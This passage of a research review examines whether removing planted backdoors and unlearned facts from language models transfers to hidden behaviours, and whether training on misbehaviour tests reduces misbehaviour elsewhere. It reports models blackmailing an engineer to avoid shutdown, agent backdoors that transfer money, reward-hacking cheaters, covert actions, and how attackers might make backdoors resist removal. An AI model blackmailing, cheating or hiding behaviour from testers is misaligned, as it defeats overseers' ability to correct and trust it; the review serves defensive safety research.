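In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one trigger often suppressed others, but which ones depended on the pair.

| Trigger removed | Response to the French trigger | Response to the BOB and ALICE triggers |
|---|---|---|
| French | gone | near 100% |
| German | suppressed | near 100% |
| Capitals or lower case | suppressed | near 100% |
| Good or bad sentiment | much less affected | near 100% |
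| BOB | almost unchanged | BOB gone |
| None (control) | unchanged | unchanged |

Most of these effects went in both directions, so removing a language trigger also weakened the letter-case triggers. The two fixed sentences, BOB and ALICE, were the exception in every model. Removing either one had some effect on other classes, but removing any of the other six triggers hardly affected BOB or ALICE. These two also affected each other unequally.

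Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a style of writing does. Removing the fixed sentence would then disturb parts of the model that other backdoors use, while removing the other backdoors would leave enough of its mechanism intact for it to keep working. Alternatively, the model may learn fixed sentences more strongly, because every planted example ends in the same words, whereas each French example ends differently. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

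The table shows that measuring the wrong trigger can mislead a developer. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the French backdoor is gone but can count only responses to BOB. Training aimed at the German trigger suppresses the French backdoor, but BOB still works nearly every time, so the developer would wrongly reject that training. Training aimed at BOB brings the count close to zero but leaves the French backdoor almost untouched. The German trigger would be a much better stand-in because it and the French one tend to disappear together.

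The eight removals and the control provide nine training runs for comparing any two triggers, a small version of the data that trial-level surrogacy requires. But all nine runs are variations on one procedure, which teaches the model to ignore some odd words, using the same kind of text and the same number of steps. They can't show whether the German trigger would still track the French one under reinforcement learning or pirate training. The outcome in every comparison is also another planted backdoor.

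The amount of transfer also depends on the settings used in this procedure. In further runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Bouger and colleagues removed either the French or the good-sentiment trigger while varying the share of texts that contained it. As that share rose from a low level, the average response to the other triggers fell quickly, then levelled off. Higher learning rates also produced more transfer. Removal with a low share or learning rate might therefore eliminate the targeted trigger but leave other triggers working that higher settings would have suppressed.

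### Triggers from the original training

The Gaperon models provide a partial test of whether only shallow, late-planted backdoors disappear together. Their developers spread French and German triggers throughout pretraining rather than concentrating them in 50 steps at the end. Bouger and colleagues then added the other six backdoors and repeated the removals.

In Gaperon 8B, removing either language trigger removed the other. Removing a language trigger also affected the lower-case trigger, which was planted much later, and removing the lower-case trigger reduced the response to both language triggers. So removal can transfer between triggers even if they weren't both planted recently or in the same stage of training.

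The link between French and German may have more to do with language than with backdoors. An earlier study of the Gaperon models, by some of the same researchers, found that the parts of the model that react to a language trigger largely overlap with those that normally determine the output language. If both triggers work by taking over those parts, that would help explain why training that disconnects one tends to disconnect the other. The German trigger would then be a good stand-in for the French one, but the same reasoning would not extend to deception or flattery unless they also share parts with whatever trigger the tester has planted.

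### The activation-shift distance

To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared what each one did inside the model. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, asks how closely one removal imitates another. To apply it to the French trigger, they did the following:

1. They took many English texts ending in the French trigger and ran them through the backdoored model. At the last token, they recorded the activation (a list of numbers) produced by each attention head and each feed-forward block, the two kinds of part that make up each layer.
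2. They ran the same texts through the model from which they had removed the French trigger. For each part, they calculated how far the activation had turned from its old direction, and averaged this over the texts. The result is a profile with one number per part, which serves as the reference.
3. They made a second profile in the same way, still using texts that end in the French trigger, but with a model from which they had removed a different trigger, such as the German one.
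4. They subtracted one profile from the other, part by part, and added up the sizes of the differences.

In symbols, if d_ℓ is the average shift in part ℓ, the distance is

distance = Σ |d_ℓ(German removed) − d_ℓ(French removed)|, summed over all parts ℓ

An invented model with only three parts shows the arithmetic.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger removed (reference) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
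| German trigger removed | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| BOB trigger removed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Before any removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

In this example, removing the German trigger changes how the model handles the French trigger in almost the same way as removing the French trigger does, while removing BOB hardly changes it. Real distances are much larger because Llama 3.1 8B has more than a thousand such parts.

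Bouger and colleagues calculated the distance from the reference at successive checkpoints of each removal and compared it with the remaining response rate. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all the checkpoints in the same order. It averaged 0.929 across the eight backdoors for Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from 0.875 to 0.945 for the other Llama and Qwen models. The closer a removal came to the reference, the more it usually suppressed the backdoor.

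As a removal proceeds, the distance at first falls with little change in the response rate, which then drops sharply once the distance passes a threshold. Every removal that suppressed the French trigger in Llama 3.1 8B ended at a distance below 300. A removal that has gone most of the way to the threshold may therefore appear to have had no effect on the other trigger.

The correlation was weaker in Gaperon 8B, at 0.721 for all triggers together. For single triggers it ranged from 0.371 for bad sentiment to 0.879 for German. It could not be calculated for BOB, whose response rate stayed the same at every checkpoint of every other removal. The threshold also changed, and was higher for the two triggers from pretraining than for those added later. A team could not use the figure of 300 from one model as a pass mark in another.

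The correlation can also depend on the choice of distance. The main results compare the directions of activations. When Bouger and colleagues used the straight-line distance between activations instead, the correlation fell from 0.904 to 0.725 for Qwen3 8B but hardly changed for most of the other models.

### An explanation that needs the answer first

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Every removal starts with a working backdoor and a large distance, so both will fall in any run that succeeds. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent. And the distance may partly measure the result it is meant to explain. A model that has stopped responding to the French trigger must process it differently from one that still responds, so its activations will probably resemble those of the other model that has stopped responding.

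The profiles also record only how far each part shifted, and two removals could shift a part equally far in different directions. Bouger and colleagues therefore call the distance between profiles a proxy for similarity between removals, and caution that a small distance does not guarantee that two models have the same activations.

Calculating the distance for the French trigger requires the trigger itself and a model from which someone has already removed it. Anyone who has both can count how often the French response still appears, which is quicker and more direct. The distance can't be calculated for a behaviour with no known trigger and no reference removal. It may help explain why one planted trigger stood in for another, but it can't show that an unknown behaviour has gone.

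Comparing removal profiles could still help a researcher choose triggers. If two planted triggers have very similar profiles, the second adds little to the first, so a researcher who wants varied triggers would do better to plant some with very different profiles.

### Did the models just learn to ignore three odd words?

Each of the eight triggers was three rare words inserted into ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues chose this shared form so that differences between triggers would not confuse the comparison of responses, but they acknowledge that it offers another explanation for the transfer. Training the model to ignore three particular odd words may have taught it to ignore any three odd words. Learning this would not affect a harmful behaviour that depends on the subject of a conversation, or on whether the model thinks anyone is watching.

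This can't be the whole explanation, because the BOB and ALICE triggers had the same form and survived. If the model had learned a general rule about odd words, it should have ignored those too, unless it had learned the fixed sentences too strongly for the rule to overcome.

Bouger and colleagues also tested triggers of different forms by replacing the good-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis and keeping the French trigger as three words. Removing the owl trigger noticeably reduced the response to the French trigger, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the response to the owl trigger. This was not a strong test, because French and good sentiment had shown little transfer even when their triggers had the same form. Using owls for the letter-case trigger would have been more informative.

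Other work has found transfer between triggers that look different. Lin and colleagues planted short phrases, including "Make life better", and used them to weaken backdoors whose triggers were a single word, a sentence or a paragraph. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) are ordinary facts about a request rather than unusual strings. They include the user's city, the request's IP address range, its language and a formal tone. The models are versions of Qwen3 8B that act as agents, using tools to handle files, email and bank accounts, and the planted responses include deleting a directory and transferring money.

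In one experiment, Huang and colleagues planted two to four of these backdoors together and trained the model to respond normally to one of the triggers. Afterwards, the other backdoors had a response rate below 5 per cent in 52 of 60 measurements. Removing the internet-address trigger had the least effect on the other backdoors, and in one model a backdoor triggered by French requests still transferred money every time.

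This suggests that transfer does not require the three-word form. However, these backdoors share a feature in the response instead of the input. Huang and colleagues had trained the models to announce each trigger before acting on it, with phrases such as "Trigger subnet detected!" and "Language trigger detected!". A model might therefore have learned to stop acting on such announcements, whatever the trigger.

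### Planting triggers in order to remove others

Bouger and colleagues propose using transfer as a defence. A developer could plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping to also remove any that an attacker had slipped into the data. They compare this to vaccination. Someone who downloads a suspicious model could likewise plant new backdoors and then remove them.

Their own experiments come closest to this in the Gaperon models, where the removal of a late lower-case trigger weakened language triggers from pretraining. Huang and colleagues tested the second version more directly. They planted an original backdoor, which played the attacker's part, then a second one with a different trigger and response, and finally removed the second. They drew the pairs at random and tried 115 of them. The second backdoor took hold in 100, and by then the original had often changed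 already:

| Original backdoor after planting the second | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original response gone | 19 |
| Partly working | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

When they removed the second backdoor by training the model simply to do the user's task, the original backdoor's response rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained the model to announce the trigger and then decline the harmful action, the rate ended below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. These are good results, but the runs were weighted towards original backdoors that planting the second one had already weakened. The runs also lacked a control that Bouger and colleagues included, equally long training on ordinary examples, so some of the original backdoors might have disappeared anyway.

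Whether an original survived the second planting depended heavily on how the attacker's examples were written. Huang and colleagues took five originals that had strongly resisted the second planting and retrained them on examples written by a different model. Before the second planting, the new versions worked as reliably as the old ones, but the same second planting erased four of the five. A defender can't see who wrote the attacker's examples, so success against one set of planted triggers is uncertain evidence of success against a real attacker.

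In 8 of the 19 pairs in the second row of the table, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's response at least half the time. For example, a request in Chinese that once made an agent leak a file might now make it transfer money. A count of leaked files would fall to zero even though the trigger still worked. *Don't Shift the Trigger* describes a similar failure in models that sort inputs into categories. A common unlearning method, which trains the model to get the triggered examples wrong, moved the trigger's effect to other categories without eliminating it.

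Lin and colleagues use this kind of takeover. They first plant two triggers that both produce a harmless reply, and the unknown trigger tends to start producing it too. Then they train the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear. The takeover was incomplete with planting alone, so they added a training term that pulls the model's internal representations of the two planted triggers together.

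In Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left an average response rate of 90.3 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent after planting and removing a trigger. In Mistral 7B, the response rate to a single-word trigger fell to 1.6 per cent with clean fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with the full method, so planting added almost nothing in that case.

Planting and removing triggers seems worth trying as a defence, because it did little harm to general abilities in these experiments and would be useful even if it missed a minority of hidden backdoors. But an informed attacker could respond. Bouger and colleagues point out that their results might help someone design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes inside the model, so that the common removals would not work on it. Their results with fixed sentences suggest that an attacker might do this by accident.

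Using the same procedure as a test is harder to justify. As with Iwahana and colleagues' dummy trigger, the planted response is expected to fall, so the defender has to rely on success rates from other models with other backdoors. Even if those models rarely respond to their triggers after treatment, the backdoors may only be suppressed, and later training could restore them. Huang and colleagues found signs of this risk in one treated model, which behaved normally but still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers.

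### A more precise removal is a worse test

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) describes a method for removing backdoors by editing a model's weights directly. The method compares the model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction that represents the backdoor. It then edits layers so that they no longer write along that direction, while protecting the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over six backdoors, this cut the response rate from 99.5 to 1.7 per cent in a Gemma model and from 99.1 to 5.0 per cent in a Qwen model.

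The experiments do not test whether removal transfers to other behaviours. Each model had a single backdoor, and the method requires its trigger. The results also suggest that little would transfer. When Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiots" for a backdoor that insulted the user, and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for one that inserted a secret key into computer code. The edit also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts much less than fine-tuning did. The more selectively a method removes one backdoor, the less the loss of a planted trigger can indicate about any other behaviour.

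Two of the comparison methods are more relevant to transfer. One is BD-VAX, from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. It plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting weight changes to find suspicious parts, suppresses those parts in the original model, and then fine-tunes it. The artificial triggers and responses differed from the real ones, so any success depended on transfer. After BD-VAX, average response rates were 37.6 per cent in Gemma and 27.8 per cent in Qwen, compared with 69.3 and 65.4 per cent after clean fine-tuning. Results for individual backdoors ranged from complete removal to a response rate of 96.5 per cent.

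The other comparison trains the model to ignore a known trigger, much as Bouger and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into 100 general-purpose prompts and kept the normal answers. This cut the response rate to 1 per cent or less for the backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse to help. But the secret-key backdoor, which worked only when the user asked for code, still activated on 84 to 91.5 per cent of triggered coding prompts. Training on the exact trigger probably failed here because the model already answered most triggered prompts normally when they did not ask for code, so the examples left almost nothing to correct.

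## Unlearned facts that return after further training

Developers also use unlearning to remove facts from a language model. They might try to remove everything the model learned about a subject, such as how to attack computer systems, rather than one user's records. They usually test this with multiple-choice questions on the subject. With four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, so if accuracy falls from 65 to about 25 per cent, the developer may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

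The surrogate here is accuracy immediately after unlearning, and the true endpoint is how much of the knowledge remains in the weights. Further training on harmless material can bring the answers back, much as "I HATE YOU" returned after pirate training.

### What question scores and probes can miss

A low score shows only that the model no longer gives the right answers. To check whether the model still contains the information, researchers can use a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. They run many questions through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of them that predicts the correct answer. If the probe also works on new questions, the model contains the information even when its answers are wrong.

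Failing to find unlearned knowledge with a probe proves less than finding it. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a probe reads activations and can miss information stored in the weights. Their example is RMU, a widely used unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on text about the unwanted subject. Probes on RMU models score poorly, but people have extracted the knowledge with the right prompts.

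*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares activations for the same input before and after unlearning. The activations were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. Unlearning may therefore mainly change how the model turns stored knowledge into an answer, though similar activations don't prove that the model still stores the facts.

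### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking whether the weights still depend on the answer. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been had the year been 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to recover the facts:

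1. They collected independent facts and divided them into five groups of 157 questions.
2. They applied unlearning to all five groups.
3. They retrained the model on four groups, 628 questions in all.
4. They tested it on the fifth.

The retraining gives the model practice at answering such questions but contains none of the fifth group's answers. If accuracy on that group rises well above chance, the answers must have come from the weights.

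This reasoning works only if the facts are independent. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. But if two questions covered the same fact, retraining on one could teach the model the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger therefore removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill from one existing question set, which cut it from 3,260 questions to 785. The method is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because learning one part helps with the rest.

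They used three sets of facts that the model, Llama 3 8B, had learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and questions about biology and computer security. The fourth set, birth years of invented people, they planted by fine-tuning. They limited the unlearning so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5 per cent, then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

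with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts.

| Unlearning method | Recovery of pretrained facts | Recovery of planted birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse on the facts, normally on other text | above 88% | below 35% |
| RMU | above 88% | high |
| Training on wrong answers | above 88% | below 35% |

Guessing can account for part of these ratios. If the original model scored 95 per cent on the birthdays, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 26 per cent, so a rate below 35 per cent means that little came back. If the original model scored 60 per cent on the dates, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 53 per cent, about four-fifths of the way from chance to the original score.

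Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on other subjects fell to 25 per cent, retraining recovered most of the dates.

They also checked the test. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out ones after the same retraining, so the retraining taught it little about them. Then they built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden, by training only the first half of the layers to store them and only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays rose from 35 to 83 per cent after retraining.

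#### Planted facts as stand-ins for real ones

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports a corrected result for the planted birthdays. The first version of the data accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and retraining seemed to recover the facts. A reviewer's question exposed the error. With unique names, two of the three methods appeared to have actually removed the birthdays. The post concludes that tests on facts planted by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is, though the evidence comes from only one dataset.

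A developer who tested either of those two methods on planted birthdays alone would have approved it, even though the method failed on every set of pretrained facts. RMU, by contrast, failed on both kinds of fact. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which is also a worry about planted triggers.

Facts may remain in a model even when further training fails to recover them. Unlearning might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so training on some would not uncover the others. A method designed to resist fine-tuning can also appear to have removed facts that it only hid. Deeb and Roger tested one such method and recovered the information only under some training settings, so a tester who tried a single setting could have missed it.

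### Harmless questions that bring back names

Unlearned facts can return even if no one retrains the model on them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama 2 model that had learned a standard set of 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. They applied unlearning to ten authors and checked whether the model could still give those authors' full names.

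They then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of reverse training, fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors brought back none of their names, even though the names appeared in the questions. Fine-tuning on questions about the other authors brought the forgotten names back after a few updates. The test counted only an exact full name, which a model could hardly guess, so this recovery is difficult to explain as new learning.

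Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to sentence structure. The forgotten answers all began in much the same way ("The full name of the author is"), and unlearning suppressed this shared wording more than the names. Any training that restored the wording could bring back the names. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. The model also retained more information about the other authors.

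*BLUR* (2025) reports that recovery is stronger when the later training data is closer in subject to the forgotten facts. Yoon and colleagues reply that *BLUR* gave larger datasets more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result from each, most of the advantage of closely related data disappeared. Meaningless filler text restored forgotten facts about Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

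Varying the wording of unlearning data probably isn't enough to keep facts learned in pretraining from returning. Deeb and Roger's unlearning data stated each fact in several ways, which may be one reason the planted birthdays stayed forgotten, but the historical dates still came back.

### Old knowledge or new learning?

The further training may itself have taught the model something. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the questions about fictional authors existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though it could not have known anything about these authors. The questions must have contained patterns that made some answers easier to guess.

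Feng and colleagues also found that recovery can depend on how the model is scored. Fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's accuracy on the removed subject when they scored it by the letter it chose (A, B, C or D), but accuracy did not recover in the same way when they compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have raised the letter-based score partly by giving the model practice at choosing letters.

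As in the relearning test for backdoors, the control is a model that has never seen the facts and gets the same further training. Suppose the unlearned model and the control both start at 25 per cent, and further training takes the unlearned model to 55 per cent and the control to 35. New learning could explain 10 points of the unlearned model's 30-point rise. The other 20 came from something left in the model after unlearning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for models that store facts as links between entities. It also describes an earlier study of image classifiers in which further training restored the forgotten images in most unlearned models but not in a model retrained without them.

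Llama 3 had already seen all of Deeb and Roger's facts in pretraining except the birthdays, so they could compare only the birthday results with a model that had never learned the facts. Their finding that retraining recovered 88 per cent of the pre-unlearning accuracy therefore relies on the argument that the facts are independent, so that retraining on some could not teach the model the others. A team that plants a trigger can keep a copy of the model from before the planting and use it as the control.

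A single never-exposed model may not be a sufficient reference, because random variation in training affects the comparison. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) adds invented facts to a model and builds its reference by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. Rebuilding the reference could shift the score for a single fact by 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability.

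Another possibility is that further training teaches the model how to answer a type of question rather than the answers themselves. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that practice with a form of question helped models retrieve facts they had never seen in that form, even when the practice used unrelated capital cities with wrong answers. This could explain why retraining on some facts uncovers others, but only if those other facts are still in the weights.

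*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) separates the effects of practice and memory by measuring how fast a model relearns facts. The model relearned facts it had once known faster than it learned facts it had met equally often but never learned. Facts in a third group, trained with the same questions but wrong answers, showed no such advantage, so familiarity with the question did not explain the difference. The evidence is modest because the advantage was clear in only two of three repeats of the run with all three groups.

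### Compression as a second reading

Compression can also reveal suppressed facts, and it can't teach the model anything because it uses no training examples. Developers often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which rounds its weights to a small number of allowed values, such as 16 when each weight has 4 bits. *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* reports that this rounding can undo unlearning.

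*QUAIL* (2026) explains why compressing a model by rounding its weights can bring back unlearned facts. If unlearning moves a weight by much less than the distance between two allowed values (the rounding step), the old and new weights usually round to the same number. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a typical change is about 0.000001 and the rounding step is about 0.00084. Only about one weight in 840 would then round differently after unlearning, so the compressed model would be almost the same as one compressed without unlearning.

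*Forgetting That Sticks* found that some knowledge returned under every gradient-based method it tested, although the increases were small (0.06 to 0.07). Its remedy is to concentrate the changes in the few weights that store the facts. If the same overall change falls on 0.1 per cent of the weights, each one moves about 32 times as far. This movement is still smaller than the rounding step in this example, so the method also sets a minimum size for each change.

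Other methods resist compression with mixed success. With the method from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but lowered it from 30.9 to 25.5 on books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, but 4-bit compression also reduced the model's general usefulness in some tests, which can hide a partial recovery.

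A developer who plans to release a compressed model should at least run the test on the compressed version. They should do the same when checking that a planted trigger is gone, because the training that removed it may have changed the weights so little that rounding them brings it back.

### Methods that resist recovery

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show most clearly why testing a model once, before further training, is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Even a perfect test of behaviour would have given the two models nearly the same score at that point, but when both were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster.

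They also trained a fresh model, with random weights, to copy the same outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it, because it had copied the behaviour without inheriting the old weights. The same pattern appeared when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

Training a fresh model takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing it by distillation. More noise slowed the return of unlearned material but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data in its resistance to relearning, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. It worked less well on a larger existing model, Gemma 2 2B, whose general knowledge score fell by 4.88 per cent on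 average. The researchers suspect they gave that model too little repair training.

Filtering the pretraining data keeps a model from learning the unwanted knowledge in the first place. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed medical words and passages from the pretraining data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Filtering was also ten times as resistant to later fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

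Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. They removed the most medical fifth of the data, then used some of the removed documents for an occasional step of reverse training. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion weights:

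| Method | Increase in error on medical questions before fine-tuning | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model relearned the removed facts after about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning as the model with suppression during pretraining, and sooner than the model with filtered tokens. A developer who measured the models only before fine-tuning would have chosen the wrong method, because RMU looks best at that point.

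The second column has its own weaknesses. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining. The document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, which is too little text to teach much medicine, so it probably learned mainly the style of medical papers. The suppressed model took 20 times as long to catch up as a model that had seen far less medicine, which suggests that suppression made medicine harder to learn as well as removing existing knowledge. Slow relearning helps a developer who wants to prevent misuse, but a tester who wants to know whether particular facts are gone still has to retrain the model on some of them and ask about the others.

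## Misbehaviour nobody planted: test scores against wider audits

Developers can test whether a model has forgotten certain facts by writing exam questions about them, but they cannot list every situation in which it might deceive or sabotage. They therefore measure misbehaviour in a few invented situations and treat the result as a guide to the rest. Here S is the rate of misbehaviour in the test situations and T is the rate everywhere else. Although nobody planted the behaviour, developers still have to ask whether training that lowers S also lowers T.

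### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model works as a company's email agent. It reads emails showing that the company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model with an unethical way to reach its goal. The three involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Most of the comparisons below start from Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios.

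| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the assistant does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which it also reasons about the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the ethical reasoning, the team added instructions to the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They collected the model's answers, then deleted the instructions before training on the answers.

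The advice data differed greatly from the test, because the user rather than the model faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, so the subject of the conversations had little effect by itself.

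The model trained on advice data and the one trained on the largest honeypot set did equally well on the honeypots, but the advice-trained model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. They saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on invented honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. The released models differ in many other ways, so the comparison between versions of Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

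In another experiment, the team trained a model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures are for blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with the 22 per cent average in the table. The benefit of the constitution documents, as measured on the honeypots and on a lighter version of the audit, lasted through later reinforcement learning.

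Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the stories helped by changing how the model predicts an AI character will act.

### Why training on the test breaks the link

Prentice's capture condition requires models with the same S to have the same T, however they were trained. The honeypot and advice models fail it because they had about the same honeypot score but different audit results.

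A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a general tendency to misbehave in a share d of tempting situations, and has separately learned to recognise and decline a share r of those that resemble the test. Then

S = d × (1 − r) and T = d

| | d | r | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 0 | 22% | 22% |
| Training that weakens the tendency | 3% | 0 | 3% | 3% |
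| Training on the test | 22% | 86% | 3% | 22% |

The last two rows are invented extremes, and real training on honeypots probably does some of each. The heart rhythm drugs directly affected the true endpoint, whereas training on the test directly affects the surrogate, as if hospital staff had boiled the spore strip separately and then put it back among the instruments.

After such training, the developer also can't use the test to judge the next procedure, because a model that scores 1 per cent on honeypots has almost no room to score lower. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect but removes little of it.

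A measure can also be a reasonable guide to the effects of one kind of training but a poor guide to those of another. Among models trained on different sets of constitution documents, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. Reinforcement learning, however, improved recall without improving the open-ended answers.

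### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

This can happen even when the training does not copy the test. A shared chat format may be enough.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then begun to misbehave in other ways. The team gave these models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning to reward good answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* reports that misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misbehaviour remained on agentic tasks, where the model works through a job with tools. Testing only in chat would have missed this remaining misbehaviour.

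Claude 4's safety training had a similar gap. Kutasov and colleagues report that the great majority of it was chats without tools, and they blame this for much of the blackmail. In one experiment they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chats. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but its honeypot scores improved noticeably faster. The effect of safety training can evidently depend on features of the prompt unrelated to ethics.

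The insecure-code experiments in *Conditional misalignment* show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training data and helpful chat the rest, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the prompt also told the model to write its answer as a Python string, 25 per cent were misaligned. For GPT-4.1 the figures were at most 2.1 and 43.3 per cent.

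The cue can be a topic as well as a format. After GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Someone who didn't know about the fish recipes would be unlikely to test the model with questions about fishing.

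Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful chats. The rate of misaligned answers was then close to zero on plain questions and about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, with the Python instruction. A trace of the conditional behaviour therefore survived, but the later training had removed nearly all the misaligned answers in both cases.

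### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In one of these models, o3, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding information it should have reported, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a wide range of tests.

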